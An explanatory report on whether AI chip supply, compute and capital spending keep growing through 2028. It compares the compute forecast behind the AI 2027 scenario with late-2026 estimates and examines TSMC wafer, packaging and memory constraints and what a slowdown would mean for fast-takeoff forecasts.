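# Will AI compute and investment keep growing through 2028, and what would a slowdown say about fast-takeoff scenarios?

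## What is being tested, and how are compute and spending measured?

Companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems on specialized chips, installed by the thousands in data centers. Compute is the calculating capacity of these chips, counted either in floating-point operations (FLOP) or in chips. Between 2019 and 2025, the compute behind leading AI systems grew exponentially, and so did the length of the software tasks those systems could finish. Many forecasters think the growth in compute is a main cause of the growth in ability.

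Some of them also expect AI to take over AI research and then improve much faster. In a fast takeoff, AI goes from being able to automate AI research to being far better than the best humans in months to a few years. A fast scenario is a dated forecast or story in which a fast takeoff happens within a few years of its writing. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Such scenarios usually assume that compute, data centers and spending keep growing fast.

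Whether AI compute and investment keep growing through 2028 depends mostly on chip factories, electric power and money. It is harder to say what a slowdown would mean for fast-takeoff scenarios, partly because people use "fast" to mean two different things.

### When AI arrives, and how fast it then improves

A timeline is a claim about when very capable AI arrives, and takeoff speed is how quickly AI improves from there. Textbooks such as CeSIA's *Takeoff* also draw this distinction. A forecaster who expects AI to automate research only in 2045, with superintelligence six months later, has long timelines and a fast takeoff. Someone who expects that automation in 2028, followed by twenty years of gradual gains, has short timelines and a slow takeoff. *AI 2027* combines an early date with a fast takeoff, so readers can easily mistake evidence against the date for evidence against the speed.

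Forecasters also measure takeoff from different starting points. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures from human-level AI to superintelligence. Tom Davidson's report on takeoff speeds for the foundation Open Philanthropy focuses on an earlier period, from AI that already has a huge impact but is below human level to AI that reaches human level. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts with an "Automated Coder", which can replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff. It ends with a superintelligence whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Full automation of AI research falls between those two points, so a takeoff measured from the Automated Coder will look longer than the same takeoff measured from full automation.

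Arrival date and takeoff speed may still be connected. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, early arrival tends to go with a fast takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, is unsure this is right, because far more compute would already exist if arrival came later.

Compute matters differently for the two claims. Its growth before AI can automate research affects when a takeoff begins. Once a takeoff has begun, new chips help only if they arrive in time, and data centers have a long lead time (the time from deciding on a project to using what it produces). In a six-month takeoff, a lab would have to work mostly with chips that existed when it began. The extreme case is a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own progress by improving its software on a fixed supply of chips.

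### From money to capability

Growth in AI compute begins with capital spending, or capex, which is money a company spends on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. The computing engineer Glenn Lockwood explains that a cloud company pays this money up front and hopes to earn it back by renting out the assets over their useful life. Most AI compute belongs to the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Epoch counts Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta and Oracle as hyperscalers. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave are newer, smaller companies that rent out AI chips and rely heavily on borrowing.

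The compute stock is all the AI chips in use at a given time, and the compute flow is the new chips added in a quarter or a year. Only part of the spending goes to chips. The rest goes to servers, networking, buildings and power equipment, and everything then has to be installed. In May 2025 CoreWeave said the time between delivery and first revenue was about three months, and by late that year it said weeks.

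Forecasters convert chip counts into H100-equivalents because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. The unit is Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s.

Each lab uses a share of the world's AI compute, usually without owning it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies, while Google DeepMind uses part of a fleet that Google also needs for cloud customers and its other services. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore separates the compute a lab uses from the compute a company owns. A lab's compute can grow faster than the world's only for a limited time. In an illustration from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), two labs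 together use 20 percent of the world's compute, and their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. After that, their compute can hardly grow faster than the world's.

The lab then divides its compute among training new models, testing research ideas (experiment compute) and serving users. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) counts training and experiments, but not serving, as research and development compute. The boundaries are blurry in practice. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, estimates that a leading lab used 40 percent of its compute for training runs in 2024 and 4 percent for experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used most of its research and development compute that year for research and experiments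 rather than final training runs. Some of the disagreement is probably due to differences in how the two sources classify trial runs.

Experiments matter because labs use them to find better methods. Algorithmic progress means improving methods so that the same capability takes less compute, which multiplies the effect of a lab's compute. A lab with ten times the compute and methods three times as efficient can train as if it had thirty times the compute.

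Researchers usually measure AI capability by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI can complete with a 50 percent chance of success. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, proposed this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then runs the AI on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

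A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. The AI usually works much faster, and its chance of success varies between tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people in the comparison have little background in each task, like new hires, so an eight-hour horizon represents much less work than an experienced employee does in a day. One of the original work's main authors, writing for METR (2026), thinks that many people overstate how precise the numbers are.

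### Spending times price-performance

Price-performance is the computing capacity one dollar buys. If a lab spends S dollars in a year and each dollar buys P units of compute, it gets S × P units. Dividing one year by the year before gives the basic identity:

**growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance**

In Dean's forecast for a leading lab, for example, spending grows 2.4 times a year and price-performance grows 1.4 times, so compute grows about 3.4 times a year (2.4 × 1.4 = 3.36). Dean gives price-performance as 1.5 in one place, but only 1.4 fits the other two numbers. Dean also calculates the 3.4 from the supply side, by multiplying the yearly growth in the world's stock of compute (2.25 times) by the growth in the lab's share of it (1.5 times).

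Growth rates that multiply are easiest to compare as logarithms. On that scale, spending accounts for 72 percent of the growth in the example. If spending stayed flat while chips kept improving, compute would grow by a factor of only 1.4 a year and take about two years to double, compared with seven months when it grows by a factor of 3.4 a year.

The identity is exact only when spending and price-performance refer to the same chips, and in published figures they often don't. Epoch AI reports that hyperscaler capex grew about 70 percent in 2025 and that chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.3 gives compute growth of about 2.2 times, but Epoch AI estimates that newly installed compute grew 2.7 times. Total capex only roughly tracks spending on AI chips, which can grow faster than the rest of the budget.

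### Stock, flow and three kinds of slowdown

The identity describes what a company buys or rents in a year. The stock also includes chips from earlier years that still work. Suppose the world had no chips before last year, then bought 4 million H100-equivalents last year and 6 million this year, for a stock of 10 million. Suppose also that each chip lasts five years, which is within the range of three to six years that Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives as likely. The table shows the stock, in millions, under three hypothetical paths for yearly sales.

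| Years from now | Sales grow 25% a year, down from 50% | Sales stay flat at 6 million | Sales drop to 3 million and stay there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 17.5 | 16 | 13 |
| 2 | 26.9 | 22 | 16 |
| 3 | 38.6 | 28 | 19 |
| 4 | 49.2 | 30 | 18 |
| 5 | 61.6 | 30 | 15 |

If sales stay flat, the stock of chips nearly triples in three years. It levels off at 30 million, when as many chips wear out each year as are added. Even after sales halve, the stock keeps rising for three years before it shrinks.

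News reports tend to use "slowdown" for a lower growth rate, a flat level, and an outright fall. With a lower growth rate, each year still brings more new compute than the last. This is what Whitfill and colleagues mean by a compute slowdown. By Epoch AI's estimate, it has already happened once, when growth in quarterly additions fell from roughly sixfold a year in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year from 2024 on, while the additions themselves kept getting larger. With a flat level, each year brings the same amount of new compute as the last, and with an outright fall, it brings less.

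It also matters whether spending or compute slows, flattens or falls. As long as price-performance improves 1.4 times a year, flat spending buys 40 percent more compute each year. For sales of compute to stay flat, as in the middle column, spending would have to fall by almost 30 percent every year. For them to halve within a year, spending would have to fall by nearly two thirds. A fall in AI companies' share prices affects the supply of chips only if companies then spend less.

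### How good the numbers are

Chip companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they sell. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI estimates the number by dividing reported revenue by estimated prices. This method gave about 2.5 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation shipped by October 2025, while the company's chief executive said 3 million. In most of Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals, the upper end is about twice the lower end. The growth rates are probably more reliable than the estimates for any single year, because an error that recurs every year largely cancels when one year's estimate is divided by another's.

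H100-equivalents are also an imperfect measure, because they are based on chips' specifications on paper and count only operations. Running AI agents also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. On Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, Jason Li estimates one year's growth in capacity for running agents at 4.6 times, compared with 2.6 times for 8-bit compute.

Capex figures come from company accounts and are more exact, but they measure total capital spending, not AI compute. Microsoft includes finance leases in its figure and Alphabet does not, so Epoch AI uses company filings to add up cash payments and new finance leases for all five hyperscalers. None of the five discloses how much of its capex goes to AI. Capex can also rise because equipment costs more, with no gain in compute. Adding the rent OpenAI pays Microsoft would count the same chips twice, because Microsoft's capex already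 includes them.

### A test for the end of 2028

Testing "continued scaling" requires a quantity and a date. The quantity used here is the total computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter, in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI estimates regularly. The installed stock of compute reacts too slowly, as the table shows, and capex measures dollars rather than compute. The leading lab's compute is the measure closest to capability, but OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has disclosed its capacity over several years, and it did so in units of electric power.

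A fair test is whether this flow at least doubles in both 2027 and 2028, so that the fourth quarter of 2028 brings at least four times as much new compute as the fourth quarter of 2026. The 2.5-fold annual pace would bring a little over six times as much, so the test leaves room for errors in the estimates and lulls between chip generations. Flat spending would fail it, because better price-performance alone would only about double the flow over two years. A multiple between two and four would therefore suggest that spending had grown, but more slowly, and a multiple below two would suggest that it had fallen. A multiple below one would mean that sales of compute itself had shrunk. Each year has to pass separately, because a boom in 2027 could push the two-year multiple past four even if sales stalled in 2028. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so the figures for the last quarter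 should be available by the spring of 2029.

A single lab can fall behind this pace even if the world as a whole keeps it, and can keep it for a time after global growth slows by taking a larger share of the world's compute. The leading labs' own compute also needs tracking, because a takeoff would begin inside a lab, but with a larger margin of error. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, so a doubling could go undetected.

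## How much growth do fast scenarios assume, and has the buildout kept pace?

Romeo Dean's compute forecast for *AI 2027*, written in April 2025, has the fullest set of numbers behind a fast scenario. Dean estimated that the world then had AI chips equal to about 10 million H100s and expected that to reach 100 million by December 2027, growing by a factor of about 2.25 a year.

Dean got this rate by multiplying two others. Chip efficiency (performance per unit of chip area) grows by a factor of 1.35 a year, in line with Epoch AI's historical trend. The total area of AI chips produced grows by a factor of 1.65 a year. Dean thought output would be limited by the production of high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that connects memory to processors. Dean expected capacity for both to double every year, but divided that growth by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make.

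| Dean's forecast (April 2025) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New compute in the year (million H100-equivalents) | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| World stock at the end of the year (million) | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
| Hardware cost per H100-equivalent | $50,000 | $40,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| AI data-center spending | $110 billion | $270 billion | $400 billion | $600 billion | $1 trillion |

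The last row includes buildings, cooling and power equipment, while the row above it covers only computing hardware.

Dean expected chip output to keep growing 1.65 times a year only through 2027. After that, AI chips would use so much of the most advanced factories' capacity that a shortage of silicon wafers would slow growth to about 1.25 times a year. With efficiency still improving 1.35 times a year, new compute would grow about 1.7 times in 2028, less than the doubling that continued scaling would require. The compute forecast behind the best-known fast scenario therefore already includes a slowdown, which begins just after the scenario ends.

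A leading lab's compute grows faster than the world's, by a factor of 3.4 a year, because its share also rises. Dean used the example of OpenAI, which had about 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, or 5 percent of the total, and would have 20 percent by the end of 2027. Dean expected two or three labs to reach 15 to 20 percent each, so together they would use 30 to 60 percent of all AI compute.

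### Training runs and experiments in AI 2027

*AI 2027* follows a fictional lab, OpenBrain, through a series of models called Agent-0 to Agent-4. Dean calculated the compute for each training run from the world's stock of compute, the lab's share of that stock, and the fraction of the lab's compute that goes to training.

| Model | Training period | World stock (million H100-equivalents) | Lab's share | Part used for training | Training compute (FLOP) |
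|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 to May 2025 | 10 | 6% | 40% | 1 × 10²⁷ |
| Agent-1 | July 2025 to February 2026 | 18 | 9% | 40% | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| Agent-2 | April 2026 to March 2027 | 38 | 14% | 36% | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Agent-3 | March to August 2027 | 60 | 16% | 24% | 1 × 10²⁸ more |
| Agent-4 | August to December 2027 | 80 | 18% | 20% | 1 × 10²⁸ more |

For Agent-1, 9 percent of 18 million is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and 40 percent of that is about 650,000. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so running 650,000 of them for eight months at 30 percent of that speed comes to roughly 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The entries for Agent-3 and Agent-4 are additions because OpenBrain makes both by training Agent-2 further.

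Training compute grows twentyfold between Agent-0 and Agent-2, while the world's stock of compute grows less than fourfold. Most of the difference comes from the lab's rising share of that stock and from a longer training run, neither of which a lab can repeat many times.

Experiment compute grows much more. Dean estimated that a leading lab used 4 percent of its compute for experiments in 2024 and projected that it would use 35 percent in late 2027, when AI would do most of the research work and the lab would run short of compute to test its ideas. Its experiment compute would rise from about 10,000 H100-equivalents to more than 5 million, or roughly 500-fold in three years. Running the AI researchers would take only 6 percent of the lab's compute.

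Dean described only the first two parts of the forecast, on chip production and on who gets the chips, as relatively independent of the *AI 2027* story. The rest, including the training runs and the lab's costs and revenue, depend much more on the rapid gains in capability that the story describes. Dean called the section on how labs use their compute a best guess. Even the chip forecast depends slightly on the story, because it includes AI helping to design chips in 2027, which raises that year's efficiency by about a tenth.

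Spending is also partly an effect of progress. Dean expected data-center owners to keep building because AI developers would soon earn tens of billions of dollars a year, and they would earn that much only if their models became much more useful. A buildout that is on schedule is therefore hard to interpret. Compute could be producing the capabilities in the scenario, or companies could be spending more because of capabilities that arrived for other reasons. If AI had stalled in 2025, companies would probably have ordered fewer chips, and the compute forecast would have failed along with the rest of the scenario.

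### Aschenbrenner's projection and the later dates

Fast scenarios already assumed very large spending before *AI 2027*. In his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted AI that could work as a remote employee by the end of 2027 and superintelligence in 2028 or 2029. Stock Alarm (2026), a website for investors, lists the essay's compute and spending projections: training clusters of about a million H100-equivalents by 2026 and, by 2030, a single trillion-dollar cluster and $8 trillion a year in AI capex across the industry.

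Aschenbrenner's figure of $8 trillion in 2030 is roughly what AI capex would reach if the recent growth rate lasted another four years. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that AI capex would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion that year. Reaching $8 trillion in 2030 from there would require growth of 68 percent a year, and hyperscaler capex has been growing about 70 percent a year. But $1 trillion is already almost 1 percent of the world's yearly output, so AI capex would have to rise to several percent of it by 2030.

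The *AI 2027* team has since moved its dates, mostly to later years. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), co-author Lifland says the scenario's overall timeline was similar to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. The scenario has a superhuman coder in March 2027, but Lifland's own median was 2030.

In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025), the group presented a new model that put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. Lifland's median was mid-2032. Most of the change came from better modeling of how AI speeds up AI research before it can fully automate coding, and less came from new evidence. The buildout had not fallen short of the group's expectations, though the group did allow for slower growth in compute, investment and staff in the near future.

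AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from mid-2026, made the forecasts slightly earlier still. A third author, Brendan Halstead, gave a 60 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035. All these newer forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible and that no government steps in to slow it.

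A later takeoff mainly changes which years of compute matter. In *AI 2027*, the takeoff lasts through 2027, and a lab uses chips that companies ordered in 2025 and 2026. In early 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland expected an Automated Coder in about 2028 and a takeoff of about a year or two. A lab on that schedule would use the compute available between 2028 and 2030. Dean's table stops before 2028, and Dean expected growth in chip output to slow at about that time.

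### The scorecard in late 2026

The forecasts in this table are Dean's, except for the forecast of the largest data center, which is Aschenbrenner's, and the last row, which takes the pace of *AI 2027* as 100 percent.

| Quantity | Forecast | Latest figure | Source of the figure | Ahead or behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | About 20 million sold | Epoch AI, May 2026 | Slightly ahead |
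| World stock, mid-2026 | About 27 million | About 31 million sold | Calculated from Epoch AI's estimates | Slightly ahead |
| Yearly growth in new compute | 2.3 times from 2025 to 2026 | About 2.5 times | Epoch AI, October 2026 | On pace |
| Leading lab's compute, end of 2025 | About 1.6 million | 1.7 million (OpenAI) | Epoch AI, September 2026 | On pace |
| Leading lab's compute spending, 2026 | $30 billion to $40 billion | About $50 billion (OpenAI's commitment) | Epoch AI, September 2026 | Ahead |
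| Largest training run by February 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (largest known) | Epoch AI, undated | Probably behind |
| Largest data center, 2026 | About 1 million | 1.1 million (projected for July) | Epoch AI, June 2026 | On pace |
| AI data-center spending, 2026 | $600 billion | Approaching $1 trillion a year | Epoch AI, May 2026 | Ahead |
| Overall AI progress | 100% | 70% to 90% | *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* | Behind |

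Dean counted chips produced, so the forecast for the end of 2025 is better compared with the 20 million sold than with the 12 to 16 million that were probably running, depending on how long installation takes. The forecast was close to the number sold because two errors nearly cancelled. Epoch AI estimates that the stock of compute tripled during 2025, which implies that it started the year at a little under 7 million, well below Dean's 8.5 million. Dean then forecast that 11 million would be added during the year, but the actual increase was about 13 million.

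There is no year-end figure for 2026 yet, but earlier estimates give a rough idea of it. Companies had sold about 12 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the total at 2.6 times that a year later, which gives the table's 31 million for mid-2026. If sales in the second half of 2026 only matched those in the first, the total would reach about 42 million by the end of the year, just above Dean's 40 million.

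Sales have probably done better than that. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, doubled its shipments of TPU compute between the second and third quarters, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of sales by company, implies total sales of about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If quarterly sales have kept growing 2.5-fold a year since then, the stock will reach about 53 million by the end of 2026, about four months ahead of Dean's forecast.

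**New compute.** Epoch AI's 2.5 is a growth rate for quarterly sales, so it is better compared with the rise in yearly additions in Dean's forecast, from 11 million to 25 million, than with Dean's 2.25, which is a growth rate for the stock. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but it is not statistically significant. It may also reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had not yet contributed any sales in the quarter that ended in July. The rounded stock estimates also suggest a slowdown. They imply that companies added about 2.1 times as much compute in the first half of 2026 as in the first half of 2025, just over a doubling, though small changes in the rounding would move this figure a lot.

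**The labs.** OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents were about 9 percent of all chips sold by the end of 2025, the same share that Dean gave OpenBrain while it trained Agent-1. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million, so OpenAI could have been somewhat behind OpenBrain or well ahead of it. In May 2026, Epoch AI cited forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts of capacity by the end of the year. That would give OpenAI about 7 million H100-equivalents, roughly four times as many as a year earlier. On Dean's path, a leading lab doesn't average that many until the first quarter of 2027.

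Compute is also concentrating among owners, roughly as Dean expected. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Dean was less accurate about particular companies. Dean expected Google's share to fall from 21 percent to 18 percent by 2027, but Google owned about a quarter of the total at the end of 2025. Dean also expected Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, to grow from 2 percent to 9 percent. It had about 3 percent at the end of 2025 and has since rented an entire data center to Anthropic. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's compute spending has grown fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A takeoff depends on how much compute the leading lab has, so it makes little difference which company that is.

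**The largest data center.** SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 had about 100,000 H100-equivalents when it opened in the late summer of 2024. The size of the largest data center has since doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, whose June 2026 data projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million in July. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still ranked Colossus 2 as the world's largest in November. Three other American sites were due to reach about a million each in October and November: Meta's Prometheus, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene and a QTS site in Cedar Rapids. Under the construction plans that Epoch AI tracked in June, the largest site at the start of 2028 will be Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents. Growth from Colossus 2 to Hyperion would be slower, doubling about every ten months. The largest sites take up to two years to build, so a new project could hardly be finished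 before then.

**Known training runs** fall furthest short of *AI 2027*. The largest one known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about half the compute of Agent-0's training run and an eighth of Agent-1's. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) rated compute growth as mostly on pace, with the size of training runs as the possible exception. The group's best guess in early 2026 was that nobody had done a run substantially larger than the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. But labs have become secretive about training compute, so a larger run could have gone unnoticed, and Epoch AI's figure may miss runs from 2026.

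One site now has enough hardware to train an Agent-1. With its 1.1 million H100-equivalents running at 30 percent of peak speed, training would take a little under five months. Training Agent-2 there would take almost two years, so a lab that wanted to finish by March 2027 would have to link several sites or use less precise arithmetic, which runs faster.

Labs may have found better uses for their chips than larger training runs. AI kept improving in 2025 without a known jump in the size of single runs. The AI Futures Project found that METR's time horizons, measured at the stricter 80 percent success rate, were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model. That was only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had originally published, but that curve contained an error.

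In early 2026 the group estimated that overall AI progress was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Counting each of the 15 numerical predictions equally raised the average to 75 percent and the median to 84 percent, because seven of them were about compute. The group preferred to average by category, since most of its uncertainty is about how much capability a given amount of compute produces. Its newer range of 70 to 90 percent leaves out the compute predictions for late 2025, so it can't be compared directly with the 65 percent estimate to measure acceleration.

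Compute was thus close to schedule, but progress as a whole ran late. This counts against the idea that the rest of the scenario will follow if there are enough chips. It also means a chip shortage can't explain most of the delay so far.

The group also estimated that if progress had continued at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When the group allowed for slower growth in training compute and research staff, the takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, starting about half a year later and ending about a year later.

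### Has money run ahead of compute?

Spending is further ahead of Dean's forecast than compute is, possibly because hardware has become more expensive. If so, each extra dollar buys less compute, which would hurt growth through 2028. The capital spending of the four largest companies provides a rough check.

| Company | Spending in 2024 | Plan for 2025, as of early 2025 | Plan for 2026, as of October 2026 |
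|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78 billion | $100 billion | About $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $52 billion | $75 billion | Up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | $56 billion | $80 billion | About $170 billion |
| Meta | $40 billion | $65 billion | Up to $145 billion |
| Total | $226 billion | $320 billion | Up to $740 billion |

The first two columns of figures come from Dean, and the plans for 2026 come from Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). This was 28 percent more than the plans Dean had used. The total planned for 2026 would be another 80 percent higher. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that hyperscaler capex had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in 2023, in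 line with an earlier Epoch AI projection.

Compute is still getting cheaper, but more slowly than Dean expected. Dean expected spending to grow 1.5 times from 2025 to 2026 and new compute to grow 2.3 times, so a dollar would buy about 1.5 times as much compute as the year before. Spending is actually growing about 1.8 times. If new compute grows 2.5 times, a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much. If it grows only 2.1 times, as the first half of 2026 suggests, a dollar buys about 1.2 times as much. The calculation is rough, because the spending figures cover only four companies and include non-AI spending.

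Chip prices alone show a similar pattern. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), Nvidia's Blackwell chips continue the long-run trend of about 30 percent more performance per dollar each year. The trend held even though high-bandwidth memory, the most expensive part of an AI chip, was perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025. Compared with this trend, the recent figures are normal and Dean's 1.5 was too optimistic.

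Part of the gap probably comes from Dean's budget for everything other than hardware. In the forecast for 2025, 11 million H100-equivalents at $25,000 each cost $275 billion, which leaves $125 billion of the $400 billion for buildings, cooling and power equipment. In 2026, hardware takes $500 billion of the $600 billion and leaves only $100 billion for the rest, although the data centers that open that year need more than twice as much new power capacity. If the non-hardware budget had grown as fast as the new power capacity, Dean's 25 million H100-equivalents would have cost nearly $800 billion in 2026. Actual spending looks much closer to $800 billion than to $600 billion.

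The hourly price of renting an AI chip, however, rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the money that a leading lab spends beyond Dean's forecast therefore goes to higher rents. This hurts the labs, but the chips' owners can use the extra income to build more computing capacity.

Companies also pay for land, buildings and power equipment well before the chips arrive. Google's Goodnight site should reach 2 million H100-equivalents in October 2027, and the Cedar Rapids site 3.5 million a month later, so some of the spending in 2026 is for compute that will not appear in the sales figures until 2027 or 2028. If this early spending explains much of the gap, a dollar of capex should buy more compute in 2027, once chips make up a larger share of spending. If the gap persists or widens, more expensive hardware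 becomes the likelier explanation.

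## How fast can chip supply grow, and what growth remains once spending levels off?

Hardware usually becomes more expensive when it is scarce, and in 2026 almost every stage of AI chip production was short of capacity. A chip factory, or fab, uses lithography machines to print circuits onto silicon wafers. Each wafer is cut into dies, which a packaging line joins to stacks of high-bandwidth memory that other companies make in their own fabs. The stage with the least capacity limits the number of finished chips, so adding capacity elsewhere doesn't increase output until that stage catches up.

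### Wafers

Dean estimates that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the wafers for about 90 percent of AI chips. In 2026, supply was tightest at its 3-nanometer process, N3, because Nvidia, Google and Amazon were all moving their newest AI chips to it. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimated that AI would take just under 60 percent of N3 output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. They expected TSMC to fall short of demand for two years, because it has to build more cleanrooms before it can install more machines. The AI buildout began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending didn't pass its earlier peak until 2025.

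The wafer shortage arrived about two years earlier than Dean expected. It hasn't yet pushed compute below Dean's forecast, because TSMC has given AI customers priority over phone makers.

That transfer can happen only once. A rise from 60 to 86 percent of N3 output gives AI 43 percent more wafers, even if TSMC adds no capacity. A further rise to 100 percent would add only another 16 percent. The phone industry doesn't have that many N3 wafers left to give up, either. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a quarter of the phone industry's N3 wafers for 2026 would make about 1.5 million of Google's TPUv7 chips. That is about 3.5 million H100-equivalents, or between a tenth and a sixth of what companies probably added that year.

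TSMC's total capacity used to grow by only about 5 to 9 percent a year, according to Park's Korean report *TSMC Sees No Sign of Slowing Chip Demand* (2026), but the company is now expanding much faster. On its October 2026 earnings call, transcribed in Chinese in Zhang's *TSMC Earnings Call*, it announced start dates for four new N3 fabs: two in Taiwan (first half of 2027 and first half of 2028), one in Arizona (third quarter of 2027), and one in Japan (2028). It is also converting older 5-nanometer equipment to N3, and it expects capacity for its next process, N2, to more than double in 2027.

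Even so, Park reports that TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. Zheng's *TSMC's Quarterly Net Profit Hits a Record High* (2026), a Chinese report on the same call, is less definite. It reports that chief executive C. C. Wei could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their forecasts. A chip supplier has reason to talk up demand, but some buyers also say chips are short. On an earlier call, quoted in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, Wei said he had asked a cloud company about electric power and was told that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck.

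### Packaging and memory

TSMC also runs the main packaging lines for AI chips, which use a technology called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues thought the packaging shortage was easing. But in July, Wei still called capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) listed N3, N2 and CoWoS as in short supply. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* suggests that the pressure continued into the autumn. A likely reason, according to Chiam and colleagues, is that TSMC plans its packaging capacity around the number of N3 wafers it can make, so it has little reason to build a surplus.

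Published figures for packaging capacity are mostly rumors, but they give a rough idea of what is possible. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), from a newsletter that translates Asian technology news, puts capacity at about 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028. Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) puts it at 200,000 a month or more in 2027. If all three figures are for the end of the year, and the 2027 figure is 200,000, capacity grows 1.54 times in 2027 and 1.3 times in 2028. If chip efficiency also improves 1.35 times a year, as Dean assumed, packaged compute would grow about 2.1 times in 2027 and 1.75 times in 2028.

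TSMC could still do better than that in 2028. Packaging equipment takes about seven to nine months to arrive, so there is time to order more. Outside firms such as Amkor can take on some of the work, and Google and Amazon have begun using a rival packaging technology from Intel.

Memory is harder to expand, because high-bandwidth memory competes with ordinary memory for the same wafers. Chiam and colleagues estimate that high-bandwidth memory needs about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, rising to almost four times with the generation that arrived in 2026. Newer AI chips also need more of it. Nvidia's Rubin has 50 percent more than the first Blackwell chips, and its successor, Rubin Ultra, will have about four times as much as Rubin.

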